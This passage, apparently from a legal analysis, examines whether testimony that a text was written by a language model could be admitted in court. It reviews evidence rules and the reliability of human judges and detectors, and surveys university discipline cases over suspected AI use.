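The compromise is common but not universal, and the two most recent federal rulings in the table went further than *Van Wyk*. Most of these linguists relied on close reading rather than statistics, so judges have not reserved the stronger conclusions for experts who use statistics. The published rulings also omit cases in which a linguist testified without objection.

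It is sensible to let an expert point out similarities between documents but not give an untested opinion on who wrote them. Jurors might overlook that two documents share an odd use of the semicolon, but they can check it once someone shows them. They can't check the claim that the same person wrote both, because that depends on how many other people use semicolons this way. But jurors who hear only the similarities are likely to draw that conclusion themselves, and they know less than the expert about how common the habit is.

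The California courts were more willing to hear testimony that a person had *not* written something than that the person had. Selznick similarly suggests that voiceprints might reliably eliminate a speaker even if they can't identify one. If a trait is truly constant in someone's speech or writing, its absence from a sample is strong evidence that the person didn't produce it, but its presence doesn't distinguish that person from others who share the trait. But few writing habits are that constant, so a linguist who rules someone out also needs to know how often she is wrong.

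In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal judge in Puerto Rico excluded a linguist in a dispute over whose voice was on a recording, because jurors could compare the voices themselves. Rule 702 requires an expert to help the jury, so a court can exclude even an accurate expert if jurors don't need the testimony.

Selznick proposes that judges apply the five Daubert questions to computational linguists and the looser approach of *Kumho Tire* to close readers. This would suit how each group works, but it would apply the looser standard to the method whose accuracy is harder to check. The President's advisers took the opposite view, and *Kumho Tire* allows either.

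### England, Canada and Australia

English courts admit an expert opinion if it concerns something outside jurors' ordinary knowledge and the field is organised enough to count as a reliable body of knowledge. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed adding a reliability test to statute. The government declined, and criminal courts were instead given guidance in 2014 that lists factors for judges to consider, such as the quality of the expert's data and how the expert allowed for uncertainty. Linguists have testified about authorship in English courts. At David Hodgson's 2008 trial for the murder of the teenager Jenny Nicholl, Malcolm Coulthard compared text messages sent from her phone after she disappeared with messages known to be hers and Hodgson's.

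Since *R. v. Mohan* (1994), Canadian judges may admit expert evidence only if it is relevant and necessary, the expert is properly qualified, and no other rule excludes it. They must also weigh the benefits of the testimony against its risks. For novel science, the Supreme Court of Canada has drawn on the Daubert questions as well.

Most Australian courts ask whether an opinion rests on specialised knowledge that the witness gained through training, study or experience, and this test puts less emphasis on error rates. Australian courts have also tried the American compromise in cases about identifying people from video footage. In *R v Tang* (2006), a New South Wales appeals court held that an expert could describe similarities between a suspect and a person on security footage, but could not say that they were the same person. In *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014), the High Court rejected even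 a list of similarities, from an anatomist who had watched footage of a robbery. The list was not based on his specialised knowledge, and the judges thought that it gave the prosecution's case an "unwarranted appearance of science". The same could be true of a linguist's list of stylistic features that any careful reader would notice.

### A proposed rule for the output of AI

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party offers a program's conclusion without an expert to defend it. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who only pressed the button and doesn't know how the system works. The committee responded with proposed Rule 707, which would hold a program's output to the standards of Rule 702 if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Rule 702 already applies when an expert uses AI to form her own opinion.

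The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. It then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda, 2026). Most commenters thought the draft's term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. They disagreed about whether the problem was already serious enough to need a rule and whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert.

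On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. The revised version before it would cover only "artificial intelligence" and require the party to give notice. The party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note treats programs whose workings nobody can explain much as the President's advisers treated examiners. A judge should usually find such a program unreliable unless an expert can show how it was trained and that it had a low error rate in studies.

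The committee chose to consult specialists before asking for public comments again, at a meeting that the legal trade site Lexvisio (2026) dated to 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the advocacy group LCJ, describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 is necessary at all. The rule's prospects are poor. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. As of December 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft and binds no court.

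Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead fill the gap by extending the hearsay rule to AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them as proof that it is true, and under his proposal a police officer generally couldn't testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Exceptions would let reliable output in. In Ontario, a committee is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the text was due in November.

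The American committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes but is holding it in reserve because few courts have had to deal with them. The draft's definition of AI-generated content includes text. A party that called a document an AI fabrication would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, and the other side would then have to show that the document was more likely authentic than not.

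Rule 707 would cover a detector's score that a lecturer printed out and could not explain. It would not cover her own conclusion, from reading the essay, that a machine wrote it, because that is a human opinion, even though it is about a machine's output. To testify to that opinion, she would still have to satisfy Rule 702 as an expert or stay within Rule 701 as a lay witness.

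## Could an opinion that a text is machine generated meet that standard?

No published ruling appears to decide, under Rule 702 or Frye, whether an expert may testify that a language model wrote a text, so any answer is a prediction from the general rules and from cases about human authors. Today a judge would probably let an expert point out features of a text but not tell jurors that a machine wrote it. If someone had measured the expert's error rate on similar texts, she would have a fair chance of being allowed to say more.

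Koebler (2026), in *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys*, reported that government lawyers used results from the detector Pangram against opposing counsel. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), they ran several defence filings in a Texas voter fraud case through the detector and attached the results, which were mixed. Judge Mark Pittman wrote that the defence's arguments were "so clearly generated by artificial intelligence", but some of the filings had already disclosed that a model had helped. There is no report that he ruled on Pangram's reliability.

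Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which a court in Minnesota excluded Jeff Hancock's expert testimony because false citations had undermined his credibility. The citations exposed his use of a model, so nobody had to judge his style. Judges have also reviewed universities' findings against students, but they ask whether the university acted fairly, as in the Adelphi University case that Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* describes.

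Legal writers have mostly addressed related questions. Selznick argues that judges should admit testimony from both linguists who read closely and those who use statistics, but the rulings that support this argument all concern human authors. Mikros doubts that current AI detectors meet the Daubert standard, because they misjudge some writers more often than others and simple tricks can defeat them.

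### Four possible witnesses

The table applies the Daubert questions, and Rule 702's requirement of reliable application, to four witnesses who might give such an opinion.

| | Forensic linguist | Frequent user with a tested record | Panel that votes blind | Expert with a detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | No known test on machine text | Yes, on magazine articles | Yes, on the same articles | Yes, on thousands of texts |
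| Error rate | Unknown | Known for that person | Known for that panel | Known for some versions and settings |
| Peer review | Of stylometry, not of her judgment | Of the study that tested her | Of the study that tested it | Of some tests |
| Written standards | None for machine text | None | A voting rule | The vendor's settings |
| General acceptance | Disputed | None | None | Disputed |
| Reliable application | Better if she has the author's earlier writing | Doubtful for other genres and newer models | Doubtful for the same reason | Depends on the version and genre |

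**The forensic linguist.** Selznick proposes eight questions for assessing linguists who rely on close reading and thinks such linguists generally do well on them. They would have more trouble if the suspected author were a machine. One question is whether research shows that the expert decides more reliably than jurors would. Selznick knows of no study that compares these linguists with ordinary people, even on human authorship, and relies instead on the fact that judges have found their testimony helpful.

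Another question is whether the expert has considered other explanations. Linguists can answer it by rating how likely two people are to share a set of features, on a five-step scale from "not distinctive" to "exceptionally distinctive". A rare misspelling may score highly because few people make it. Balanced sentences and words like "crucial" can't score highly, because many people write that way and models learned it from them.

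The profession also has no written method for examining suspected machine text. Selznick counts an association of computational linguists, TALE, as evidence of standards, but its requirements for fellows, such as publishing research, don't cover how to examine a text. In states that use Frye, a judge would also have to decide whose acceptance counts. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, a 2026 paper, argues that forensic AI has no settled professional field that could accept a method.

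A linguist can judge authorship better if she can compare the disputed text with work that the named author wrote under supervision. The comparison could support an opinion that this person probably didn't write the text, a kind of opinion California courts have allowed, but not an opinion that ChatGPT wrote it.

**The frequent user.** Rule 702 accepts skill and experience as well as degrees, so a freelance editor could qualify. The closest comparison in case law is the perfume tester in *Kumho Tire*, whose expertise also comes from experience. Of the five frequent users Russell and colleagues tested, the best candidate would be User 5, who caught 140 of 150 machine articles and mislabelled 2 of 150 human ones. Because the test included only 150 human articles, User 5's true false positive rate could be as high as about 4%. Even at that rate, User 5 would be about 23 times as likely to call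 a machine text "machine generated" as to call a human text that.

User 5 does worse on the other questions. The specialists who reviewed the study assessed how the researchers counted errors, not how User 5 reads. The closest thing to a written method is the guidebook of clues from frequent users, and the words it lists as suspicious appear in almost any article. User 5 was also tested only on short articles for a general audience, and the machine-generated ones came from models that companies have since replaced.

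A lawyer can also consult several readers and use only a favorable opinion. If ten frequent users, each with the 6.2% false positive rate of the later batches, judge a human-written text and their mistakes are unrelated, there is about a 47% chance that at least one calls it machine generated. The lawyer can then call that reader as a witness, and federal procedure ordinarily keeps the opposing party from learning what the other nine thought.

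The majority vote of the panel of five frequent users has the best record of any human judge, and it labelled none of 150 human-written articles as machine generated. One person, probably the researcher who ran the panel, would have to present its verdict in court. Courts already hear this kind of evidence in trademark cases, where an expert reports the results of a consumer survey. The opposing lawyer may ask whom she surveyed, whether her questions were leading, and whether respondents knew who was paying for the survey. A lawyer could ask the same questions about a panel.

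In a criminal trial, the panel's members might have to testify themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that an expert who relies on an absent analyst's statements to support her opinion is usually presenting them as true, so the defendant may be entitled to question the analyst. The panel's record also applies only to its five members, so if two dropped out, the new panel would need its own test.

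An expert who uses detection software can cite the strongest record of testing. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts as machine generated. A judge would still want to know which version produced the expert's score, because in September 2026 Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno tested.

Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon (2026) describe the likely objections in *86% fake*. Detection tools have no universally accepted standards, many are proprietary, and an expert who can't explain how a tool reached its result will struggle under Rule 702. Their main example is a score of "86% likelihood" that a video is fake, given without considering whether file compression had affected it. A text could also score high for other reasons, such as a formulaic genre or heavy editing by a model.

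The vendors' own statements would help the side challenging the opinion. Pangram's *AI detection for legal professionals* calls a result a "probabilistic signal, not dispositive proof" and recommends against using it as standalone evidence. Turnitin gives a similar warning about disciplining students, according to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*. A lawyer could also ask who ran the tests. Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* notes that four Pangram employees co-wrote a University of Maryland study that used Pangram to estimate how much American news contains AI-generated text. Their involvement doesn't make the detector inaccurate. Independent tests have found few false positives, and a judge would give those tests more weight than the company's own.

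Good results in the laboratory may not carry over to a real case. EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results* reports that a Canadian team's tool for assessing court evidence did well in the laboratory, but its algorithms didn't agree enough to be useful in two real-world attempts.

An expert could instead test for a watermark. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, scored three openly available watermarking methods against the Daubert questions, and none satisfied more than two of the five. The methods' detectors missed most of the marked texts, and paraphrasing removed nearly every mark they had found. These misses mainly show that failing to detect a watermark proves little. Two of the three detectors flagged none of 237 paraphrased human texts, so a positive result could still be good evidence. The experiment used small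 models and 30 marked texts per method, and did not cover the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI run.

A party might try to avoid calling an expert. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* warns that some AI output could be admitted into evidence with only a written certificate of the system's general accuracy. At least one judge in a Frye state has ruled that out. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case in which an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot, the court held that AI-generated evidence must first pass the state's test for expert reliability, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The judge had put the same question to Copilot on three computers and received three different answers.

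### The case for admission

Courts already hear from firearms examiners, who make false matches about as often as the best frequent user makes false accusations. In the study that satisfied the President's advisers, examiners made a false match in 1 of 66 definite verdicts. User 5 wrongly accused 1 of 75 human writers. In Daubert, the Supreme Court wrote that science offers no certainty, and it named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury as the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

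Excluding the expert also leaves the question to jurors, who are worse at answering it. They will read the disputed text and form their own view of who wrote it, probably with as much confidence and as little skill as the ordinary readers in experiments. The jurors in *Arce-Lopez* could compare the voices for themselves, but most jurors could not do the equivalent with machine-generated text, so a tested reader would give them help they need.

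A civil claimant only has to show that her account is more likely true than false. A witness's verdict with a likelihood ratio of 14, which the frequent users' verdicts had in the later batches, is enough to meet that standard for a juror who initially thought there was a 7% chance that a machine wrote the text. Lawyers may soon want to use such evidence, and Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony* predicts that parties will hire experts in AI detection when they dispute whether a document is authentic.

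### The case against

The comparison with firearms examiners fails because the two error rates describe different groups. The firearms study tested 218 examiners, so it gives some idea of how the next examiner will do. Russell and colleagues tested five people chosen for their high scores, and even those five did not all stay accurate. Cross-examination before the fourth batch could not have revealed that User 3 would fail on text from a newer model.

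Models also change faster than anyone can test witnesses. A lawsuit about a report from 2026 may not reach trial until 2028, and by then the company may have withdrawn the model that the author is accused of using, so nobody could generate new texts from it to test the witness.

Rule 702 requires a witness to apply a method reliably to the facts, and a judge can't tell whether the witness has done so without a written method to check against. A fingerprint examiner who skips a step has departed from a procedure that another examiner can describe. But one frequent user may look at vocabulary and another at quotations without either breaking a rule.

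A model will often have at least edited the disputed text, and the frequent users' error rates don't cover such texts. Since the 2023 amendment, a judge can't simply leave that gap to be addressed in cross-examination.

These objections are decisive against an untested reader. They are weaker against a tested reader, because a party could answer most of them by testing her on the right texts. Citing the results of Russell and colleagues for a different reader would not answer them.

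### Between a full verdict and exclusion

A judge who finds both cases persuasive can follow the *Van Wyk* compromise and let the linguist describe features of the text without naming its author. The judge in that case also let the expert say how common he had found a particular habit. Jurors need that information for machine text too. If they hear that a report uses "crucial" nine times, they may take it as proof of ChatGPT, because newspapers have told them that chatbots use the word a lot. They also need to know how often human authors of similar reports use it. If the linguist has counted, an opposing expert can repeat the count. Without a count, a list of features may mislead jurors more than a direct opinion that a machine wrote the text, because the list looks factual.

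Softening the opinion to "consistent with machine writing" would not solve the problem, because almost any competent prose fits that description. Judges have allowed firearms examiners to say that marks are "consistent with" a particular gun, but that finding excludes many other guns.

The witness could instead state a likelihood ratio. She might say that her verdict is 12 times as probable if a model wrote the text as if a person did, and leave the jurors to combine that with the other evidence. Many people would take this to mean "it is 12 times more likely that a machine wrote it", which implies a probability of 92%. But a juror who had put the chance at 10% on the other evidence should raise it only to 57%. The judge would have to make sure someone explained the difference, perhaps with that example.

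Rule 403 separately allows a judge to exclude evidence when the danger of misleading jurors or of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. The word "substantially" favours admission, so a judge would more often limit a tested witness's testimony than exclude it. A detector's score is more open to exclusion because jurors who see "87% AI" on a screen may let it influence how they read the whole text, as the teachers tested by Du and colleagues did. This would be less of a concern in a trial without a jury.

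### An invented dispute over a commissioned report

Suppose a port authority pays a consulting firm $200,000 for a 40-page market study. The contract, signed in March 2026, forbids the firm from generating text with AI but allows software that corrects language. After reading the study, the authority's managers believe ChatGPT wrote it, and the authority sues in federal court for its money back. The lead consultant says she wrote the study and used ChatGPT only to polish her sentences.

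The authority's lawyers make their proffer, which means they tell the court what their evidence would show. They offer three items:

- A freelance editor will testify that ChatGPT generated most of the study. Before the lawsuit, a university laboratory gave her 100 consulting reports by people and 100 by models on sale in spring 2026. She caught 88 of the machine reports and mislabelled 3 of the human ones.
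- A linguist will testify that the study differs from the consultant's earlier reports.
- One of the lawyers has attached a Pangram report that marks 71% of the text as AI-generated.

The firm asks the judge to exclude all three. The editor's verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 29, or about 12 if her false positive rate is as high as such a small test allows. The test also used the right genre and recent models. But at the hearing, the firm's lawyer asks how often she calls a human report machine generated after ChatGPT has polished it. The contract allows such polishing. She doesn't know, because the laboratory gave her no such reports. If she made that mistake one time in three, the ratio would fall to less than 3. She also admits that the authority's lawyers told her what they suspected before she read the study.

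The judge would probably exclude the opinion that ChatGPT generated the study, because the editor's test doesn't distinguish what the contract forbids from what it permits. The editor could still describe features of the text, such as a conclusion that repeats the introduction, and report how often they appeared in the 100 human reports. The linguist could list differences from the consultant's earlier work, as long as she said that an editor, a colleague or a model could have caused them. The judge would exclude the Pangram report, since the lawyer who ran the scan can't explain it. An expert who could cite independent tests of that version of Pangram on edited business writing would have a better chance of getting the result admitted.

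Another judge might follow *Kleiman* and let the editor give her full opinion, leaving the firm's lawyer to point out the missing test to the jury. The 2023 amendment makes that harder to justify, but either ruling might survive an appeal.

The parties may settle the matter without any of these witnesses. After a 2020 explosion in Houston killed three people, the manufacturer 3M hired an engineer to write an expert report for its defence. A lawyer for the other side noticed a five-page document that seemed to be AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). The engineer's deposition stopped for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. One prompt asked for a report showing that 3M was 0% at fault, according to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. The lawyer's suspicion started the inquiry, and the logs provided the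 proof. The port authority's lawyers could likewise ask for the consultant's drafts, file history and prompts.

### What a validated protocol would need

If chat logs are missing, an opinion based on the text could matter more. Solan has argued for proficiency tests for linguists, and such tests could also show whether someone can identify machine-generated text. The examiner would take a large test before any dispute and follow a blind procedure in each case.

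The large test should use texts similar in length and genre to those in dispute. The human texts need a proven origin. Reports written before ChatGPT are certain to be human, but an examiner may recognise their age from the events they mention, so the testers would have to remove such clues or pay professionals to write new reports under observation. The machine texts should come from models that were available when the disputed text appeared. Some prompts should simply ask for a report, and others should ask for one that will pass as human. Since companies withdraw old models, someone would need to save samples from each new one. Mikros similarly recommends benchmarks that researchers keep up to date.

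A third group should contain human drafts that a model has edited lightly or heavily. Mikros describes work in which Cheng and colleagues use software to identify a model's role, such as author, editor or paraphraser, and to estimate how much the model contributed. An examiner could do the same, which would fit most contracts and university rules better than choosing between "human" and "machine". She should also be free to answer "cannot tell", and the testers should report her error rates with and without those answers.

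The test would have to be large. An examiner who makes no mistakes needs about 300 human texts to show a false positive rate below 1%, and one who makes two mistakes needs about 630. Reading 630 articles at the pace of Russell's judges would take roughly 65 to 85 hours, and longer reports would take more. Mikros also wants error rates for different groups of writers, so the test would need a separate set of several hundred texts by second-language authors. A laboratory independent of the examiner and of any detector company should run the test, and another should repeat it.

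In an actual case, the procedure could run as follows:

1. A coordinator mixes the disputed text with 20 decoys of the same kind. Ten of these are human, and the rest are generated or edited by a model. The examiner doesn't know which text is in dispute or which side is paying.
2. She gives a verdict on each text and writes down her reasons, without seeing a detector's score or another examiner's view.
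3. The coordinator reveals the sources and reports every verdict, including the mistakes on decoys.
4. A second examiner repeats the work separately, and the party discloses every examiner it consulted.

The decoys show whether the examiner is suspicious of everything that day, but they can't establish her error rate. Even if she clears all ten human decoys, her false positive rate could be as high as 26%, so she also needs the large test. An opposing expert can check her written reasons, for instance by counting how often a phrase she called unusual occurs.

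An examiner with this record could answer the Daubert questions about testing, error rates and standards, and publishing the test would address peer review. General acceptance would take longer, so she would have more difficulty in a Frye state. A federal judge might well let her report her verdict along with her error rates and a likelihood ratio. For most disputes, including one over a $200,000 report, the preparation would cost too much for one party, so a university or professional body would probably need to test examiners who then work on many cases.

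## How have universities and courts ruled on such judgments so far?

Universities have punished students partly because teachers thought the students' writing was machine generated, and a state appeals court has let one such punishment stand. No court in the cases below tested how often the people making that judgment were right. Under the Daubert standard, a judge checks an expert's method before a jury hears the testimony. That standard applies to evidence in court, but these disputes usually begin in campus hearings, which have much looser rules.

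### Why judges seldom examine the method

The University of Minnesota's *Student Conduct Code Procedure* describes how a large public university handles an accusation. Often the instructor lowers the grade and the student accepts it. The instructor must still report the case to a central office, which usually proposes a penalty. A student who rejects the penalty can have a hearing before a committee of faculty, staff and students, where she may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the other side's witnesses. Court rules of evidence do not apply, so a witness can give an opinion without anyone first having to show that her method is reliable.

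The panel may find against the student only if the information as a whole makes a violation more likely than not, a standard lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. The same standard applies whether the student faces a workshop or expulsion. At a base rate of 10%, a university that wanted to be 75% sure before expelling anyone would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 27, about three times what this standard requires.

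The student can then appeal to the provost, who must defer to the panel's conclusions and its view of which witnesses to believe, as long as any evidence reasonably supports them. A court that later reviews the case also defers, and asks whether a reasonable panel could have reached the decision. If one panel put the chance that a student used AI at 55% and found her responsible, and another put it at 45% on the same evidence and cleared her, a court could uphold both decisions.

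Public universities must also provide constitutional due process, which in a disciplinary case mainly means notice of the charge and a fair chance to answer it. Private universities must follow their own rules. A university can meet either requirement without knowing how accurately its teachers identify machine-generated text.

Judges reviewing a disciplinary decision generally work from the campus record, so a student who wants to challenge a teacher's ability to recognise machine-generated text should do so at or before the campus hearing. Emily, the London student, gave her university a linguist's report comparing her essay with her earlier writing before it decided her case.

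### Yang and the University of Minnesota

On 5 August 2024 Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour exam that allowed class materials but no AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the four faculty members who graded it suspected he had used AI. According to a summary by the law firm LCW, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), they suspected this because the answers seemed inconsistent with his earlier writing and contained ideas the classes had not covered. The graders also compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, including several exact matches.

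Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response. He chose a formal hearing over accepting expulsion. On 15 November 2024 a five-member panel voted unanimously against him and ordered his expulsion. According to Brown, the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although the university had submitted a detector's score over Yang's objection. It accepted that the graders could identify AI-written work, and cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. The Minnesota Daily described him as apparently the first student the university had expelled over AI. He also lost his legal status as an international student.

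Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to treating a person's recognition of machine writing as expert evidence, and LCW calls the graders' statements expert testimony. But neither LCW nor Brown mentions any test of how often these graders mistook a human answer for a machine's. The number of graders also adds little assurance, because colleagues who grade an exam together share their suspicions. The university teachers in *DEDICAITE* had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If four such teachers suspected the same text and their mistakes were unrelated, the combined ratio would be about 18, which would raise a 10% chance of AI use to 67%. If three of them merely followed the first, the chance would be only 19%.

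The matches with ChatGPT's answers could be much stronger evidence than an impression of style, depending on how long the matching passages were and how often an honest candidate's answers would also match. Yang was allowed to use his class materials, so he and ChatGPT could have given the same textbook definition. Comparing other candidates' answers with ChatGPT's would have shown how common such matches were. ChatGPT's answers also vary each time, so repeating a question and keeping the answer closest to the candidate's will produce more matches.

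Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence" at that stage. The rule is sensible for most evidence, since the other side can't prepare a reply to something produced during a hearing. But the ruling meant the panel did not see how much ChatGPT's answers varied. Yang's side could have shown this by submitting a set of saved answers beforehand.

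The professors also pointed to an earlier homework assignment. TechSpot reports that Yang submitted it a year before the exam and that it contained the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning. The stray instruction is good evidence that someone used a model on the homework, but weaker evidence that Yang used one on the exam.

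### What the courts decided about Yang

Yang sued in federal court, arguing that the university had violated his right to due process. The judge dismissed the case on 31 October 2025. According to LCW, the judge found that Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. To support his claim that the decision itself was arbitrary, Yang had to show bad faith or a substantial departure from accepted academic norms, and he had shown neither. That test goes back to the Supreme Court's *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985).

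Reports differ on whether Yang can refile his claims. LCW writes that the court dismissed the case without prejudice, which would let him refile. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) says one claim was dismissed with prejudice, which would bar him from refiling it. Both could be right. The judge considered the claims about procedure premature because Yang had not exhausted his remedies in Minnesota, so the judge may have left those open and permanently dismissed only the claim that the decision was arbitrary.

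On 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals also ruled for the university, in case A25-0342. Yang had complained of interruptions, time limits, restricted cross-examination and unreliable evidence, including AI-generated material and the detector's score. According to Brown, the court found that none of this showed a breach of the university's procedures. Yang also said he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing, but the court answered that he had known about the AI evidence for months.

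The court concluded that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding. It did not decide for itself whether Yang had used AI, and Brown's account gives no sign that it considered the graders' error rates. A future panel could cite the ruling to show that it may believe experienced graders when other evidence supports their judgment. The ruling doesn't establish that such graders are usually right, or that a panel could expel a student on their impression alone.

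Other tribunals may rely on a panel's finding that a student used AI. Yang had also complained to a state administrative court that the university broke data-protection law by giving his information to ChatGPT and a detector. Judge Megan McKenzie dismissed that complaint in the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *Order of Dismissal* (2025). She noted that Yang had cited no law against using AI software to investigate cheating, and that the exam answers in his exhibits did not identify him. Her reasons also included the university panel's finding, made on a balance of probabilities, that the answers were AI-generated, which she had no power to overturn.

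### Newby and Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, won his case against Adelphi, a private university in New York, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. Justice Randy Sue Marber decided it on 28 January 2026 in the Supreme Court of Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name, so her decision does not bind judges elsewhere.

Newby submitted a World Civilization essay in November 2024 after working with a tutor from a university programme for students with autism and related conditions. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it zero and filed a report that Turnitin had scored it as 100% AI-generated. He also wrote that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant, but denied that AI had fabricated the essay. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written.

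Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, nevertheless sent Newby a notice of violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to decide the matter for itself, but "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". He encouraged Newby to reply that AI had not written the essay. Lacombe rejected Newby's appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

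Marber annulled the finding for several reasons:

- The professor's email, at a minimum, undermined the charge on which everything else depended.
- Adelphi did not let Newby have an adviser of his choice, which its own code of conduct promised.
- Lacombe did not consider the results from the parents' detectors.
- The same official issued the finding and ruled on the appeal, so Newby had no meaningful appeal.

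The first reason, which treats Oelze's email as a retraction, is the most debatable. Oelze criticised the procedure and helped Newby contest the charge, but the passages Marber quotes don't say that he had changed his mind about the essay. The other reasons concern Adelphi's own rules and don't depend on that reading of the email. Adelphi had argued that only its academic integrity code applied, not its conduct code, which lists student rights. Marber disagreed because nothing in the conduct code exempted such cases.

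Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring the disagreement among three detectors, one of which gave 100% and two 0%. If all three were judging whether AI wrote the essay, at least one result was badly wrong. She did not try to resolve the disagreement or rule that Turnitin was unreliable. She also did not discuss whether readers or software are more likely to mistake autistic students' writing for a machine's. She ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record but did not grant his request for the return of his tuition.

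The case is also weak evidence of how courts will treat a teacher's judgment that a text sounds machine generated, because the charge, as Marber describes it, relied on software and a conversation about Grammarly.

### A history project in Hingham and an exam at Yale

In *Harris v. Adams*, the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued after the school punished him for using AI on a history project, a documentary script about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. The inquiry began when Turnitin flagged part of the script, but it relied mainly on other evidence. His teacher found from the document's revision history that he had spent about 52 minutes in it and pasted in large blocks of text. Most of his classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The script also cited books that do not exist. The student said that he had used Grammarly's AI for research and ideas.

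The school gave the student zeros for parts of the project and a Saturday detention. His parents argued that the student handbook had no rule about AI. In November 2024 Paul Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, refused to order the school to raise his grade and clear his record while the suit continued. He thought the evidence supported the school's conclusion that the student had copied AI-generated text and knew this was wrong. This preliminary ruling was based on the family's chances of winning and did not decide their claims.

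The time a student spends in a document isn't conclusive by itself, because she may have drafted in one file and pasted the result into another. An honest student who did this could usually produce the first file, but she would find it much harder to explain a citation to a book that doesn't exist.

The Yale dispute is still unresolved. A student in the university's executive MBA programme sued as John Doe in February 2025. *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell, describes his claim that Yale falsely accused him of using AI on a final exam after a detector flagged it. He says the detector is biased, which is true of some detectors but not others. He also alleges that Yale first suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI or giving him fair notice of the new charge.

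If he is right about that, Yale punished him for how he responded to the suspicion without establishing whether it was correct. These are his allegations, and Yale's account may differ. By 31 July 2026 the student was suing under his own name, and the federal suit had grown to 13 counts, according to Almontasaf's *AI Dispute at Yale Turns into a Federal Lawsuit with 13 Counts* (2026), an Arabic-language report. He had paid $208,500 in tuition and also received a failing grade.

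### A court that used a detector itself

In order AP760 of 2026, the criminal chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court cited a detector's result against a lawyer, as a sign that AI had produced the lawyer's filing. Readers then ran the order through the same detector, which flagged it as machine generated too.

The readers' experiment does not show that the judges used AI. If they did, their use may have been legitimate, since Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted in 2024 that judges may use such tools for support if the tools do not replace their own reasoning. Or the detector may misclassify formulaic legal Spanish as machine writing, in which case it may have misclassified the lawyer's text too. If it flagged human legal texts half as often as machine ones, a flag would raise a 10% chance of AI use only to 18%. The court could have checked for such errors by running the tool on a few hundred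 of its own rulings from before ChatGPT's release.

A university panel that relies on a detector can hear from the student before it decides, but a lawyer who first learns about a detector's score from the ruling has had no chance to question it.

### What has survived review

| Case | Evidence apart from a reader's impression or a detector's score | Procedure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hingham | Revision history, invented books, student's account | Judge found no unfairness likely to win the case | Court refused to block the penalty, November 2024 |
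| Yang | Matches with ChatGPT's answers, irrelevant sources, inconsistent testimony | Notice, advocate, full hearing, separate appeal | Upheld by the state appeals court, February 2026 |
| Newby | A disputed conversation about Grammarly | No adviser, contrary evidence ignored, same official on appeal | Annulled, January 2026 |
| Yale | In dispute | In dispute | Pending in July 2026 |

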